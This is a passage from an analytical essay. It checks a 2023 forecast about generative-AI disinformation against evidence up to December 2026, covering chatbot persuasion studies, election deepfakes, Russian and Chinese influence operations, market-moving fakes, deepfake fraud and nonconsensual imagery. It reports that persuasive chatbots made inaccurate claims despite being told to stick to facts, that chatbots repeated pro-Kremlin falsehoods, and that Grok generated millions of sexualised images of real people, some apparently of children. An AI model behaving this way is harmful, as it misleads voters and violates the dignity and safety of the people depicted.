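A companion study in Nature, by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, tested the same approach with candidates in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of it remained a month later. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their elections in 2025, a chatbot arguing for the candidate they liked less moved opinion by around 10 points, according to Science News. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

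Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with political advertising, which realistically moves vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison makes the chatbots look more persuasive than they were, because a three-point rise in how warmly someone rates a candidate isn't the same as three percent of the vote, and the American chats seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

Claim 3 was also about posts in a feed, which differ from paid conversations. The participants had agreed to take part and they read what the model wrote, while someone scrolling through a feed can skip a post in a second. Nobody in the chat argued the other side, whereas the next post in a feed may contradict the last one. In the voter study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, but Risk 3's bots would pretend to be ordinary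 citizens.

If a ten-minute political chat moves opinion by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred would have such a chat, the average shift across the electorate is 0.1 points, falling to about 0.04 after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues call this limited reach a "critical bottleneck", and the critics of Risk 3 had pointed to the same problem.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot may be less of an obstacle when they already use it. Someone who asks an assistant for help with dinner starts the conversation by choice, and Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, told Science News that politics could slip into the answer. In that case the danger comes from whoever controls the assistant. Risk 3 did not mention this possibility, although the 2026 edition of Top Risks came close when it described AI companions that steer what people believe.

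### Do AI fakes lower trust in everything else?

The last part of Claim 3 is that trust would "erode further". Repeated surveys such as the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report can track how many people trust the news, but they are poor at showing why that number changes. ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time, so there are almost no countries without it to use as a comparison. Wars, elections and politicians' attacks on the press also affected trust in those years.

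In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues report an experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. They showed a randomly chosen group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-made ones, and compared them with readers who had not seen this. Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations and trust in news, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell by 0.1. These changes are modest: if trust follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations moves a reader from the middle of 100 readers to about 46th place, counting from the least trusting.

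The same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 percent right after the experiment. Campante and colleagues found that 1.1 percent more subscribers had stayed after five months, which cut the number who left by about a third, implying a drop from roughly three in every hundred to about two. Their explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable relative to others when fakes are more common, even if readers trust it a little less.

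Here a trusted institution gained as trust fell, which conflicts with Bremmer and Kupchan's assumption in Risk 3 that institutions that depend on trust suffer when it falls. A poll would have recorded only the fall in trust, because a survey that asks people how much they trust the news can miss what they do in response.

The finding is limited because the participants already read a serious newspaper and had somewhere to turn. People who distrust every major outlet might respond to the same warning by giving up on news or relying on partisan sources they find more congenial. The experiment also tested a warning rather than the fakes themselves, so it supports the critics' argument that alarm about AI can lower trust on its own. Newspapers may have a commercial reason to sound that alarm. A later trial in the AEA RCT Registry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on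 News Consumption* (2025), involved about 100,000 subscribers of a large German outlet. According to the registry, its hypothesis was that news of AI's abilities would encourage readers to engage more with an outlet they trust.

Some loss of trust is also sensible. After the three-party tests, Jones told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that people "should be much less confident" that a stranger online is human. A fall in trust is damaging only when people stop believing trustworthy sources, but Risk 3 treated every fall as damage.

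The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment took place in 2025, so it cannot show that the forecast for 2023 was correct. As of December 2026, it supports a weaker version of Claim 3, that worry about AI fakes makes people a little more suspicious of all news. The literal version, that most citizens cannot reliably tell fact from fiction, remains unproven.

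## What happened in elections, state operations and markets

American campaigns began using generative AI in 2023, but mostly under their own names and without the bots described in Claim 4. On 25 April, hours after Joe Biden announced his re-election bid, the Republican National Committee released a 30-second video of an imagined second term, with a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a locked-down San Francisco. A small label identified the images as AI-generated. On 5 June, an account run by Ron DeSantis's campaign posted an unlabelled video that mixed real photographs of Donald Trump with apparently AI-made ones of him embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for Covid restrictions. In July, a group supporting DeSantis ran a television ad in Iowa that used a clone of Trump's voice to read a post he had actually written. Trump won the nomination easily, but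 nobody measured how any of this affected voters.

The best-known fake of the primaries came in January 2024, three weeks after the period covered by Risk 3 ended. Thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call that used a clone of Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Biden won the primary anyway. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, though a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

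### Spain, Pakistan and Poland

Generative AI barely featured in Spain's election on 23 July 2023. Spanish fact-checkers dealt mostly with older kinds of falsehood, such as rumours of postal vote fraud. The clearest foreign attempt at interference was a copy of the Madrid regional government's website with a false warning that the disbanded Basque terrorist group ETA would attack polling stations. Russian-language Telegram channels spread the copy, which could have been made without generative AI.

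Pakistan's vote was delayed until 8 February 2024, and the most prominent use of AI in the campaign was one that Bremmer and Kupchan had not foreseen. Former prime minister Imran Khan had been in jail since August 2023, and the authorities were obstructing his party, the PTI. In December the PTI held an online rally at which a clone of Khan's voice gave a four-minute speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. The party disclosed that the voice was AI, and the rally drew more than a million views on YouTube. Candidates allied with the PTI went on to win more seats than any rival, though sympathy for Khan alone may explain that. Deceptive fakes also appeared, including recordings in which Khan seemed to call for a boycott. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) groups Pakistan with India and Indonesia as countries where candidates themselves used AI heavily in their messages.

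Poland, which Claim 5 called Russia's "most obvious target", voted on 15 October 2023. The AI incident that drew the most attention there was domestic. In August the main opposition party, Civic Platform, released an ad in which a clone of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice read out leaked government emails. The party made clear that the voice was artificial only after people complained. Russia may have been indirectly involved, since Polish officials had blamed hackers with Russian links for stealing the emails, but the theft happened before generative AI was widely available. No public evidence shows that Russian AI content affected the vote. Turnout reached a record 74 percent and the pro-EU parties won a majority, as Bremmer and Kupchan had expected elsewhere in their list.

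In Iowa, Pakistan and Poland, campaigns used a cloned voice to speak words that the politician had written or approved. Senate Republicans did the same in October 2025, with a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a sentence he had given to a reporter. Risk 3 divided content into fact and fiction, but these ads mix the two. The words are accurate, while the voice adds a tone and confidence that the politician never gave them.

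### The disputed recording in Slovakia

The strongest candidate for an AI fake that changed a national election result comes from Slovakia, which Risk 3 did not name. Two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, a recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The recording came out during the legally required campaign silence before the vote, when the media could do little to rebut it. Nobody has publicly established who made it. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, 18 percent to 23.

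The exit polls that put Šimečka ahead do not show that the recording mattered, although people who think it did often cite them. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so their results would already include any votes that the recording changed, and the gap between the poll and the count must have another cause. Smer had also led most polls before the recording appeared. In the *Misinformation Review* in 2024, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik put more weight on Slovakia's low trust in institutions and on politicians who had spread similar stories for years. The recording may still have moved some votes, but no one has shown that it moved enough to close a five-point gap.

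### Counts across many elections

King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, covered 112 national elections from January 2023 onwards and found AI-enabled interference in 19. Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so the number could still rise. The institute later counted 16 confirmed viral cases in Britain's 2024 general election, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* (2024) quotes the institute as finding "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the American campaign that autumn.

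The institute's Sam Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, that there was no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He reasoned that other falsehoods, including false statements by politicians and influencers, were much more common, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. He did find that people were confused about what was real. For example, one British candidate received abuse because an edited profile picture led people to believe wrongly that he did not exist.

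In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database for the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Of the 22 cases of campaigning by candidates or supporters, 19 seemed meant to improve the material, for instance by translating a speech. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors or photo editors. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or mislabelled footage, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one in the American election.

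The cost comparison weakens Risk 3 less than it seems to, because it covers a single fake. One video costs only a few hundred dollars, but a thousand at that price would cost several hundred thousand, and Bremmer and Kupchan were worried about fakes on that scale.

All these counts also depend on a journalist or fact-checker noticing an item, so they miss fakes that nobody recognises and most messages in private groups. The largest gap is in text, because a post by a bot looks like any other post. A list of 78 items, or even the 133 in a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, is therefore useful evidence about deepfakes but very weak evidence about the bots in Claim 4. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that "too little data is available to draw concrete conclusions", and so rejects both the early panic and the later verdict that nothing happened.

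### From rare fakes to routine advertising

AI content has become more common since those counts. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes new uses in that year's elections, including financial scams and attempts to keep voters at home. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote. Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) cites the video as a sign that such incidents are no longer isolated.

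In a poll of British adults around the local and devolved elections of May 2026, 30 percent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-made item about a politician (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). The figure depends on people recognizing AI content. Some will have missed good fakes and others will have suspected real pictures, as happened with a genuine photograph of the Scottish leader John Swinney that his party had hastily edited. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes that case and several AI fakes, but the fact-checkers' biggest investigation of the campaign was into misleading bar charts on printed leaflets.

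The sharpest rise was in American campaign advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 figure was only around $60,000. The $187 million covers promoting the ads, not making them, and the definition of an AI-made ad is broad. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), which had found at least 164 such ads by early September, counts any that AI tools "generated or enhanced".

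Republicans nevertheless lost races up and down the ballot. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats. The results don't quite prove that the ads failed to sway voters, because a president's party usually loses ground in midterms and Republicans might have lost by more without them. But they do show that an enormous increase in AI content, with the money to put it in front of voters, did not prevent losses for the party that used it most.

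Claim 4 had failed by the end of 2023. One of the three votes it covered had not happened, AI hardly mattered in another, and the American cases were campaign videos. By December 2026 AI was an ordinary campaign tool, which supports the forecast that politicians of every kind would use it. But most documented use was by named campaigns that paid to reach their audience.

### Russia: more output than audience

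The closest match to the predicted bots was a Russian bot farm. In July 2024 the US Justice Department seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts that it tied to the operation. An employee of the state broadcaster RT had organised work on its software, Meliorator, since 2022. The software created fictional people in bulk, with photographs and biographies, and had them post messages and like each other's posts. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies listed Poland and Spain among the countries it had targeted. Bremmer and Kupchan deserve some credit, since such a system was already in development when they wrote. But fewer than a thousand accounts is a small operation, and the agencies published no evidence that many real people had paid attention or that the accounts had focused on the Polish election.

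Other official and company reports also show a lot of AI content but little evidence that it reached a large audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, two of them Russian and one Chinese. It rated their reach on a scale from 1, for posts that stay in one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy response or violence. None of the five scored above 2. That September, American intelligence officials said that Russia had produced more AI content about the US election than any other foreign power, but that AI was an "accelerant" of influence operations and had not yet revolutionized them. In October 2025 Microsoft said it had found more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, over ten times as many as in July 2023. That figure does not measure how many people saw the content.

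AI companies can observe only the people who use their own products, so their reports don't cover operators who run open models on their own machines. The Russian-linked website DC Weekly is at least a partial example of this limit. Its operators could be studied because they left traces of OpenAI's model in their articles, which more careful operators would not do.

Russia may also have found a way to reach people through chatbots without building its own audience. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites with few human readers, publishes millions of articles that chatbots may pick up. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots questions built around the network's false claims and found that they repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. A later study in the *Misinformation Review* found a rate of 5 percent, mainly on obscure subjects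 where the chatbots had few better sources. The difference comes largely from the choice of questions. A typical user probably sees the network's claims rarely, but someone who looks up a new rumour may find little besides them.

In 2023, Russia adopted the tools, as Claim 5 predicted, but no evidence supported the claim's main example, Poland. By December 2026, the growth in output was well documented, but there was still no evidence that it had changed a vote in a NATO country.

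### China: propaganda abroad and surveillance at home

Claim 6 proved more accurate, with evidence for it appearing within the year. In February 2023 the research firm Graphika reported that Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese network of fake accounts, had used commercial software to create AI newsreaders for a fictional broadcaster called Wolf News. None of the videos had more than 300 views. In January 2024 a China-based operation spread AI-made material during Taiwan's presidential election, including videos about a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft called this its first confirmed case of a state using AI-made content to influence a foreign election. The candidate Beijing opposed still won, and Carr and Köhler note that the deception quickly came to light.

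The more serious evidence concerns Chinese communities abroad. In October 2023 the Canadian government said Spamouflage had left thousands of comments on the pages of dozens of members of parliament. The comments claimed that a Canada-based critic of the Communist Party had accused the politicians of crimes. The network also used probable deepfakes of the critic. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user connected to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a large campaign against dissidents. According to those reports, operators in one case had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

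Intimidation doesn't need the large audience that propaganda does, because a threat succeeds if a single person reads it and stops speaking in public. Claim 6 predicted both abroad. Counting views is a suitable way to measure the propaganda, but it badly understates the intimidation.

China's domestic surveillance is the hardest part to check because the state does not publish what it uses. OpenAI's reports include two cases of people who wanted to build surveillance tools, though neither case shows a working system. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write sales material and fix code for a tool meant to monitor posts about protests in Western countries. In October 2025 it described a user who asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing transport bookings with police records.

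### One fake picture and the stock market

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was probably made with AI, and its creator is still unknown. One account that posted it, "Bloomberg Feed", had no connection to the news agency but displayed the blue tick that anyone could by then buy. RT also repeated the story. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent. Within minutes, the local fire department denied the story and prices recovered.

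This AI fake moved a market before the deadline, which fulfilled the mildest reading of Claim 7. That looks less impressive given that false news has also moved markets without AI.

| Date | False item | Role of AI | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Hackers post news of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account | None | S&P 500 falls about 0.9 percent and recovers within minutes |
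| 22 May 2023 | Picture of an explosion near the Pentagon | Image probably AI-made | S&P 500 falls about 0.3 percent and recovers within minutes |
| 7 April 2025 | Headline about a 90-day pause in American tariffs | None known | S&P 500 jumps several percent, then falls back after a White House denial |

In each case, traders reacted to one short item that appeared to come from a trusted source and concerned something they already feared or hoped for. Bremmer and Kupchan had instead predicted that a large volume of AI content "will overwhelm" high-frequency trading and strategies based on public sentiment. No recorded case fits that description. Trading firms have strong reasons to filter out unreliable accounts, because a strategy that was easily fooled by false posts would soon lose money.

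A simulated wave of public anger is more plausible. When the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in August 2025, conservatives protested, its shares fell about 7 percent in a day, and the company restored the old logo. PeakMetrics, which sells online threat monitoring, estimated that bots wrote nearly half of the posts about the company on X in the first 24 hours. The case resembles what Bremmer described to Bharara, but there is no public evidence that generative AI wrote the posts, and the bots amplified a dispute that also involved Trump and many real customers.

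### Theft instead of scandal

Impersonation has harmed companies more through fraud. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million.

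Claim 7 correctly predicted that executives would be impersonated, but it also predicted that scandals and selloffs would follow. Arup is held in trust for its employees, so it has no share price to fall. Simple checks can also stop this kind of fraud. Later in 2024, a Ferrari manager became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

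Official statistics measure the scale of fraud but not how much of it is due to AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Schemes that trick businesses into sending payments, the category closest to the Arup case, accounted for $2.8 billion of that. Criminals ran such schemes by email long before voice cloning, and victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Even if every one of these schemes had used a deepfake, which is certainly not so, they would account for only about a sixth of the reported losses.

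### Losing control over one's likeness

Claim 2, that people would lose control over their likeness, has come close to the truth for many women and girls. Graphika counted 24 million visitors in September 2023 to 34 services that make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. In January 2024 an AI-made sexual image of Taylor Swift had about 47 million views on X before the platform removed it. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians in the 2024 campaign and warns that it could deter women from standing. Risk 3 discussed likeness only as a means of deception, but such images can humiliate their subjects even when every viewer knows they are fake.

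The largest episode began at the end of December 2025, when users of X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress her or put her in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so the total includes some images of fictional people and some that their subjects may have wanted.

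Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. By mid-January X had restricted the feature and said it would no longer let Grok edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Software for making such images had existed for years, but now one company had built it into a social network, where the victims' photographs and the audience also were.

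Lawmakers have given people back some control over how their likenesses are used. In the United States, Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, and Britain's ban on creating them took effect in early 2026. Tennessee extended its protection of a person's likeness to include their voice in 2024, with musicians in mind.

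Politicians have weaker protection, because courts are wary of limits on political speech. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted 20 American states with laws on AI-made election falsehoods, 15 of them passed in 2024. Most require a label. California, Minnesota and Texas banned some deepfakes outright, but a federal judge suspended one of California's laws on free-speech grounds. There is no federal rule, and labels are easy to leave off. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos in the midterms had none. In Britain, the Electoral Commission (2026) tried out detection software during the May elections and had an analyst check each suspected deepfake, but it could only ask platforms to take deepfakes down.

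Taken literally, Claim 2 was false in 2023 and still is, because victims in many countries can now have an image removed and its maker prosecuted. But these rights mostly apply after the fact. People whose photos are public can do almost nothing to stop a stranger from making the first fake, and 48 hours is long enough for millions to see it.
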